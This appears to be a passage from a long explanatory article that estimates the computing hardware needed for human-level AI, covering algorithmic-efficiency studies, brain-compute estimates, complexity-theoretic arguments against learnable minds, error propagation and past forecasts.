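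One explanation is that much of the gain came from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the data from that of the recipe for building a model. Patel and Han took one published recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes.

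The result may be different for large models, because poorly chosen text wastes a smaller share of their capacity than of a small model's. The benchmarks also favour a particular kind of text, since a collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than one made of web pages. Better filtering also draws on a limited supply of text, because most of the collections were selections from the same web crawl.

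### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation, which matters more for hardware estimates. They let the gain from a new method vary with the computing available. If training a model takes C operations with the old method, and the new method gets the same result with C/f(C) operations, then the gain is f(C). Earlier studies mostly assumed that f is the same at every scale.

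The gain from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. Finding a name in an unsorted list of ten takes five or six checks on average, and an alphabetical list cuts that to about three. With a million names, the same improvement cuts 500,000 checks to about 20.

For AI training, suppose that the error above its floor is proportional to C to the power −*a* with the old method and −*b* with the new one, where C is the number of operations used and *b* is larger than *a*. To match an old run of C operations, the new method needs a number of operations proportional to C to the power *a*/*b*, so it reduces the computing needed by a factor proportional to C to the power 1 − *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, that factor is proportional to C⁰·², and a developer with 100,000 times as much computing gets a factor ten times as large from the same idea.

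The team trained three kinds of small language models to see whether this happens in practice. The first was a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The second was a transformer without four improvements that researchers had made since 2017. The third was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. LSTMs were a leading design before the transformer.

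As computing grew, the two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the four improvements are worth about the same small factor at any scale. Improvements also overlap. Multiplying all the individual gains over the LSTM would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain on small models was only 7.9-fold.

The LSTM fell further behind the modern transformer as the runs got bigger. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else the team counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total is only about 20, less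 than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

The 352 figure is much less certain than the 29. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure is reliable only if the trend holds over five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more careful tuning might have made their LSTMs scale better.

| What researchers measured | Period | Total reduction in training computing | Reduction per year | Source |
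|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown |
| Language models, from published results | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| Language models, from experiments extended to 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Small language models, recipe and data together | 2019–2025 | about 15-fold | 1.6-fold | Dwarkesh Podcast |
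| Language models, including post-training | recent years | – | 10-fold (best guess) | Epoch AI |

How long the football field would need depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Cotra's median estimate for training a brain-sized network with a short horizon was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods had improved 10-fold a year, by mid-2025 the same network would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, or eight days on the field. At 2.1-fold a year, it would still have needed more than 50 years. The eight-day figure is hard to believe, because Grok 4's training used about five times as much computation and didn't produce a human-level system. Either methods improved more slowly than 10-fold a year or Cotra's starting figure was too low.

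All these measurements concern training. The amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability has also fallen, though researchers have studied this less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and took about the same amount of computing to train. It has about 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it needs at most about a ninth as much computing per token.

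Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training computation. But they have to train the large model first, so the first human-level system may need far more hardware than smaller models later distilled from it.

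### Minsky's and Yudkowsky's very low estimates

Marvin Minsky thought ordinary computers were already fast enough, which implies that H_min is very low and that researchers lacked only the ideas. *Beyond AI* put his level at 10¹¹ operations a second. Two years later its author wrote for the Foresight Institute that graphics cards costing roughly $500 could do a couple of trillion operations a second. That was 20 times Minsky's level, and nobody built a human-level AI on one. This isn't evidence against Minsky, since he could answer that nobody had the right program, but it does show that his claim is of little use in deciding what hardware to buy.

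Language models give Minsky some support. At 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a top-end PC of 2007 had enough processing speed to run a model with 5 billion active parameters at 10 tokens a second, and models of that size now write fluent prose. Memory would have slowed it to a token or two a second, because the PC would have had to read 5 gigabytes for each token. Still, a home computer could have done part of what people then considered a distant goal, if someone had been able to supply the parameters. Finding them took computers far more powerful than any that Minsky's contemporaries had.

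Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, gives a much lower estimate. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms, and mentioned the 44-fold gain in image recognition. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually ran it on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether that would take closer to a hundred years or a thousand.

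Byrnes knows of no written argument for either figure, and repeats an objection to the 286 based on vision. A modest video feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers about 9 million pixels a second. A 286 runs at roughly 10 million cycles a second, so it has barely one cycle for each pixel, and even simple processing takes several. This rules out ordinary sight but not necessarily intelligence, since blind people are intelligent too. Byrnes's own, broader objection is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a world as complicated as ours, and that the chip is too slow to make up for this by working things out afresh each time.

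The 1995 computer is harder to rule out, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a suitable program doesn't exist. But a program that people might write in a thousand years has no bearing on how many servers anyone needs now. Byrnes asks the more practical question of how much hardware people will need about three years after they learn how to build a human-level AI.

### Byrnes's gaming PC and the brain's memory

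Byrnes gets his computing figure by lowering Carlsmith's. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better count of synapses than 10¹⁵, because many neurons have fewer connections than the large cells of the cortex. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and one FLOP per spike, the brain then needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The graphics card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Memory is a bigger problem. One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses comes to 100 terabytes, some 4,000 times what the card holds. The case for a gaming PC therefore depends on the brain storing far less information than it has synapses. Byrnes argues for this by comparison with GPT-3:

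1. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at full precision, and he guesses that compression could reduce this to about 100 gigabytes with little loss.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on as any person does, so a person's share would fit into about 1 gigabyte.
3. About a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

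Ten gigabytes is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes. That rate seems to him, if anything, too high.

Byrnes suggests that a brain uses so many synapses to store so little because one fact may have to take part in a thousand different calculations, each needing its own synapse. His clearest example is the visual cortex, which has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a different part of the scene. Every patch has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store the edge detector once and use it everywhere.

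Several readers objected. One pointed out that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes a language model of 2022 already stored everything needed for human-level language, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Another cited Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, that is 9 gigabytes of text alone. This persuaded Byrnes to raise his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so its owner would need five cards or would have to keep most of the system's knowledge in the PC's slower main memory.

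The best reply is that a network usually learns better with much more capacity than the finished knowledge requires, which Byrnes came to accept after publishing his argument. He now thinks the cortex may use most of its capacity to track a huge number of tentative ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case one gathers enough support. A machine that only applied what it had already learned could discard these ideas. But Byrnes believes a real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it would need at least some of that spare capacity. He expects this to matter for less than 1 percent of the brain's activity. That is a guess, and distillation gives it limited support, since DistilBERT has only 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT, while Byrnes's estimate compresses the brain about a thousandfold.

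There are also objections to the speed estimate. One is Cannell's point that chips handle sparse connections badly. Another came from a critic on X, who argued that a synapse is equivalent to about 1,000 FLOP/s, which would put the brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and require more than a thousand of the cards. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a machine that could pass a test of human parity. Byrnes thinks the forecasters may have assumed that no important new algorithms would be found.

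His greatest worry about his estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it several years later. In that case, H_min could be as low as he thinks even though every system people built needed a data centre. But even the Metaculus figure is within the theoretical speed of two GB300 racks, about a thousandth of the football field.

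### Whether finding the algorithm takes plentiful hardware

Discovering a program may take many football fields of servers, even if the program itself can run on one gaming PC. According to *Beyond AI*, Moravec made a similar argument about the early history of AI. He thought a slump in funding during the 1970s and 1980s had cancelled out the improvement in chips, and that the field was held back because researchers had no more computing power at the end of the period than at the start. The book adds that scarce computing led researchers to prefer methods that ran quickly on their machines, so they were optimising programs before they had any that worked.

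The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also support this. If an idea's value grows with scale, a researcher with a small computer may see only a modest gain and drop the idea. Some ideas might even look harmful until someone tries them on a large run. Ho says that training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, and became valuable only with much larger models. Small tests can also overstate an idea's value. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

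Byrnes finds it plausible that a start-up or a university group will come across a much better algorithm first, because people tinker far more on small machines than on the largest ones.

The measurements partly support him. The transformer's advantage was already 7.9-fold at the easiest target Gundlach and colleagues set, which is hard to overlook, though the small runs didn't show how large it would become. The 12-fold gain from better data showed up in training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, each of which the football field could finish in a tenth of a second. Much of that gain came from choosing text and checking whether a small model improved. So plentiful hardware seems to matter more for finding out which ideas will still work at scale than for coming up with them.

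AI systems might change this by doing the research themselves. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents in many evaluations have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. Such tasks are only a narrow part of AI research, though some people took the results as a sign that it would soon be automated.

The AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but everything that worked resembled methods already in the literature. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports a similar result for an automated research system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The system's successful changes were mostly small adjustments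 to existing settings, and some just changed the random numbers that training starts from.

Agents do worse when their answers can't be scored automatically. AI as Normal Technology describes two case studies in which agents worked on research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents completed all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

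AI agents had meanwhile solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a lack of raw ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A computer can check a proof almost instantly, but testing a new training method requires experiments that cost money and give noisy results. A larger budget would pay for more experiments. However, Prime Intellect's models also differed in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted the results, and extra servers don't supply that judgement.

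## Testing the argument that no amount of hardware would be enough

A football field of servers won't be enough if nobody can find an algorithm that does what a mind does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to prove that developers won't find one by their current approach. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists, but they claim that finding it by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of computing.

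### Problems that outgrow every computer

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, *n*, which for a delivery route might be the number of stops. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is intractable if every method for it eventually needs more steps than any fixed power of *n*. A common example of such growth is 2ⁿ steps, which doubles the work each time *n* rises by one.

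The last column of the table assumes that the field of GB300 racks performs 3.6 × 10²⁰ steps a second.

| *n* | *n*² | *n*³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps on the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | almost none |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 10¹⁵ | 3 microseconds |
| 75 | 5,625 | 421,875 | 4 × 10²² | under 2 minutes |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 110 years |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8 million | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 10³² years |

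A thousand fields would cut the 110 years to about six weeks. But if *n* rose from 100 to 110, the thousand fields would again take more than a century. So intractability, if it applied to building a mind, would be a much worse problem than a high estimate like Cotra's.

Many practical problems belong to a class called NP, meaning that a computer can check a correct answer quickly (in polynomial time), whether or not it can find one quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists expect that none does.

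### The proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of *n* bits. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies:

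probability that *A* picks a human-like behaviour ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours and |*B*ₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are four possible behaviours and only one is human-like. Guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time, so if *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, a program that succeeds 26 percent of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

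To prove that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for it would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard. They call that problem Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with a source of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved a result which makes this NP-hard. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

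1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the labelled strings from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect short program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

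This would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So if no method can do that, even one that makes random choices, Dr. Ingenia's learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They regard today's systems as decoys that stop looking human-like when tested rigorously. They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because combining the pieces would be intractable.

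### Whether human behaviour is hard to learn

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the original paper uses one symbol, a script *D*, for two different sources of examples. In the description of the problem, *D* is the pattern of situations and behaviours found in people. In the proof, it can be any pattern of examples that a fast program could generate. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already believed, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources that fast methods can't learn from.

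He points out that the mathematics would stay the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which AlexNet was trained. The same proof would then show that learning to sort those photographs is intractable, although AlexNet did it in 2012. It would also show that even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues' distinction between narrow tasks like chess and open-ended abilities like perception doesn't answer this objection, because their proof never uses it.

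Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of the game. A learning method can work well for one kind of structure and be useless for others, and Guerzhoy argues that any proof about human-like AI has to take this into account. Children presumably inherit a method that suits human behaviour.

The original paper and a social media post by van Rooij both suggest, as a partial defence, that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, because a fast program must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out very little. The proof still allows strings of nonsense that no person would produce, and the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable.

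He also considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption. But people have limited working memory and usually do such calculations on paper. If the examples include those written steps, or computer code for the same procedure, learning may become much easier. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, no program can learn to predict the result, but neither can another person, so human-level AI doesn't need to.

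Language models provide a rough test. The scaling law described earlier implies that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP typically gives about a 14 percent probability to the token a person actually wrote next. Random guessing among 100,000 possible tokens would give it 0.001 percent. Models are therefore thousands of times better than chance at predicting writing, a large part of human behaviour, although van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard. By the same scaling law, halving the remaining avoidable error takes about 50 times as much computing, which is steep but polynomial growth. Neither figure refutes the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, but people never face situations of unlimited size.

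### How more memory helps with the hard cases

In the hard cases Hirahara constructs for his proof, a computer can easily find a program that fits the examples by using Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit.

Dr. Ingenia's problem is hard in these cases only because the limit *K* rules out the longer program. That program has to store about one bit for each bit of the situation, so a situation that takes a million bits to describe needs a program of about 125 kilobytes. Finding it takes roughly 10¹⁸ steps, which the football field of servers could do in well under a second. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Dr. Ingenia can raise *K* by buying more memory; in these cases, a very small purchase would solve the problem.

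Some other sources of data remain hard to learn even if the program can be any length. Hirahara notes that computer scientists can prove this if they assume that certain kinds of cryptography are secure. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore base a similar theorem on cryptography, but they would still have to show that learning human behaviour is like breaking a code.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

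A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, but the cases people need to solve are often much easier. The NP-hard travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a version with 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. By May 2004, researchers had proved that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

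Gwern Branwen collects many such examples in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He was answering a different claim, that computational complexity would prevent AI from becoming much more capable than people, but several of his points apply here. An algorithm can use patterns in the data it is actually given. An engineer can also change the problem, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. And a computer can often find a nearly perfect answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

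Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem still applies if a nearly perfect answer is acceptable, because Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance. A learning method can get around the theorem by taking advantage of patterns in human behaviour, unless that behaviour turns out to be as hard to learn as the worst cases.

Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, brains probably can't solve them quickly either. To outperform people, AI would only need better rules of thumb than the ones they got from evolution, and rules about as good would be enough to match them.

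### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, computer-checked proofs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the best-known assumption about how slow the worst cases must be. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". There are 2ⁿ choices to try. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case.

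OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, found by their AI models. As Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time but not in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Subexponential growth can be far slower than exponential growth. For example, if a method took 2 to the power √*n* steps, it would need 1,024 steps when *n* is 100, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ for trying every combination.

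The new algorithms will not soon make computers faster at everyday work. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that the result does not affect how such formulas are solved in practice. Existing programs were already good at that. Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic of the hypothesis, says in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve these problems "all the time in practice".

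Van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hirahara proved his result without it, although Ilango had needed it for an earlier result about a closely related problem. If P and NP differ in the way most computer scientists expect, Dr. Ingenia's general problem is still intractable.

However, the refutation weakens their claim that learning would take an astronomical amount of computing. An intractable problem's running time only has to outgrow every fixed power of *n*, and it can do that fairly slowly. For example, *n* to the power log₂ *n* eventually outgrows them all, but when *n* is 100 it comes to about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which the field's servers could perform in less than a microsecond. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting much faster growth. Some learning problems may still grow exponentially, but an engineer can't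 calculate how many servers a problem of a given size needs from NP-hardness alone.

A month later, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that a different kind of problem is hard. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the proof shows no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a matrix in a polynomial number of steps. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP either, and it has no direct connection with learning human behaviour.

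### Finding the program and running it

Even if learning human behaviour were intractable, the estimates of the hardware needed to run a mind would not change. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the program Dr. Ingenia is looking for may run in polynomial time, so a single chip might be able to run it even if no amount of hardware would be enough to find it.

Their theorem also doesn't cover brain emulation, because people building an emulation would measure the brain's wiring instead of working out a program from examples of behaviour. They would still face the measurement problems described earlier.

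The theorem undermines the idea that a large enough server farm is bound to produce human-level AI whatever the data. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Anyone who expects more training to be enough needs evidence from human data, such as scaling laws and tests of what trained models can do. That evidence might show that training needs far more hardware than people hope, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how much.

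### Penrose's claim that thought is not computation

In books published in 1989 and 1994, the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding isn't a form of computation. Van Rooij and colleagues, like AI developers, assume that it is. Penrose relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves at least one true statement that the rules can't prove. He argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they can't be following any fixed set of rules that a computer could run. He suggested that the brain uses physics that nobody has discovered yet. If so, no amount of ordinary computing hardware would be enough, though a machine that used the same physics might be.

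The main reply is that Gödel's statement is only guaranteed to be true if the rules are consistent, and people can't establish that for whatever rules describe their own thinking. Those rules might be far too complicated for anyone to examine, and they might not be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. A mathematician can show that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but a computer following the rules can prove that too.

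Penrose's argument also concerns what mathematicians can know in principle, whereas a human-level machine has to match what people actually do. Mathematical insight was his best example of something he thought computation could not produce, but by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

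## Combining the uncertainties and turning an estimate into a date

Unless Penrose was right, some amount of ordinary hardware would be enough to run a human-level program. To estimate that amount, we multiply figures that nobody knows precisely: how much computing the brain does, what fraction of their theoretical speed the servers reach, and how efficient the program is compared with the brain. The result is a range, which should come with a probability.

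### Adding up the errors

When an estimate multiplies several figures, the errors are easiest to track in powers of ten, where multiplying by 100 becomes adding 2. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 forum post about forecasting, compares the total error to a random walk. Each wrong guess moves the answer up or down, and some of the errors cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two could put the answer off by a factor of 32 if they all err in the same direction, but the typical error is a factor of between four and five.

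Take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the middle estimate of the computing needed. Suppose the standard deviations, in powers of ten, are 1.5 for the brain, 0.5 for the hardware and 2 for the algorithm. A standard deviation of 1.5 means that the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 32 of the estimate. If the three errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is:

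√(1.5² + 0.5² + 2²) = √6.5 ≈ 2.5

In a normal distribution, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is about 4.2 powers of ten each way, so the range runs from 6 × 10¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A top-end PC from 2007 was faster than the low end, and reaching the high end would take seven LineShines.

The three spreads are subjective judgements, but they show that most of the uncertainty comes from the algorithm. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how much computing the brain does, the 90 percent range would shrink only from 4.2 to 3.4 powers of ten each way. Knowing the hardware's real speed exactly would hardly change it.

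### The chance that one field is enough

At 5 percent of its theoretical speed, the field of GB300 racks delivers 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 4.26 powers of ten above the middle estimate, or 1.67 standard deviations, so the chance that the field is fast enough to run one human-level mind is about 95 percent.

This assumes that somebody has the right program, because the spread for the algorithm covers only how efficient the program is. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that anyone has such a program would halve the result, to about 48 percent. By the same calculation, the 2008 field of Blue Brain cabinets had a 46 percent chance of being fast enough, but nobody then had the right program to run on it.

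The errors may not be independent either. If dendrites do much more than Carlsmith's simple models allow, his figure for the brain is too low, and programs written by people who overlooked this may be inefficient too. The errors would then add up. They could also offset each other. If the brain does a great deal of computing only to compensate for its slow and noisy cells, a high count for the brain means there is more computing that a good program could leave out.

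| Assumptions | Combined standard deviation | Chance that the field is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 95% |
| Brain and algorithm errors tend to add up (correlation 0.5) | 3.1 | 92% |
| Brain and algorithm errors tend to offset (correlation −0.5) | 1.9 | 99% |
| Standard deviation of 4 for the algorithm | 4.3 | 84% |
| Standard deviation of 4.7 for the brain | 5.1 | 80% |
| Middle estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2.5 | 69% |
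| Middle estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2.5 | 25% |

The standard deviation of 4.7 is based on Carlsmith's estimate that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10 percent. A value of 4.7 makes that chance exactly 10 percent, while 1.5 would make it about 1 in 30,000, which implies far more confidence than he expressed. The last row uses Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power and is the only one where the football field of servers is more likely than not to be too slow.

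The forum post also shows how the method can fail. In its example, a guess at the number of car dealerships in the United States came out at about 6,000, when the real number is 60,000. The guess assumed too many salespeople per dealership, too little time per sale and no idle hours, all of which made the answer too low. The post adds that if one figure is off by an infinite factor, the answer will be too, however good the other figures are.

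### From an amount of hardware to a date

To turn an estimate into a date, a forecaster divides the hardware needed by the hardware available and works out how many years of growth would close the gap. In 2017 AI Impacts did this for hardware that matches a brain at the cost of a human worker:

years = log(*H*/*C*) / log *R*

*H* is the performance per dollar needed, *C* is the performance per dollar available, and *R* is the factor by which the available performance per dollar grows each year. Using the extremes of the ranges for all three gave dates from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. Using probability distributions instead narrowed this to between 14 years before and 22 years after, because the extremes are unlikely to occur together. With a wider range of brain estimates, the dates ran from 31 years before to 99 years after, or from 1986 to 2116.

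The illustration above has the same problem. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, an increase of 4.2 powers of ten would take 24 years. The 90 percent range for the date of the hardware alone would then cover nearly half a century.

### What forecasters predicted

| Forecast | Hardware | Result | AI | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
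| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Right | Human-level machines by about 2028, on one reading | Open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ in 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ in 2015–2024 | Right | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 in the 2020s | About right | Machines match all human skills by about 2050 | Open |
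| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2023 | Too high by a factor of about 200 | – | – |
| Markram, 2008 | A machine able to model a whole human brain by 2018 | Wrong | A complete working model by 2018 | Wrong |
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in spending and fall in chip prices | Close | 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Open, but probably too late |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, made the most precise hardware forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower limit for the brain and got an upper limit of 10¹⁷ by counting signals at synapses. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by October 2005, and Summit passed the upper one in 2018.

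Bostrom's forecast for the software was much less accurate. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by 2012. Researchers made a breakthrough that year with AlexNet, but they trained it with backpropagation, the standard method for artificial networks. Bostrom had thought this method worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50 percent chance and said he had only meant to set out the case for it.

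Moravec expected in 1998 that home computers would match the brain before 2030. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC, at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, nearly reached Moravec's figure by January 2023, although the whole PC cost more than $1,000. Moravec wrongly assumed that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so cheap to hire, so he thought AI research would have to wait for computing to become affordable. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024.

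He did expect training to need more hardware than running, and suggested that factories might use supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the machines inside robots. But a computer with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take about 160 years to do the computing used to train Grok 4. The order of events he predicted has held up better. He described human skills as a slowly flooding landscape, where the water would cover theorem proving long before hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

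Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). At the prices Goldman and Rapp reported, $1,000 spent on a GB300 chip in 2026 buys at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. Both parts of Markram's prediction also failed. By Bostrom's estimate, simulating the entire brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times what Summit could do in 2018.

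### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten article. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review uses a 2025 analysis by John Crox to compare her assumptions with what happened.

Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Crox's figure was 3 times. She had relied mainly on the 44-fold gain in image recognition, adjusted it downwards, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Because of this and smaller errors, "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

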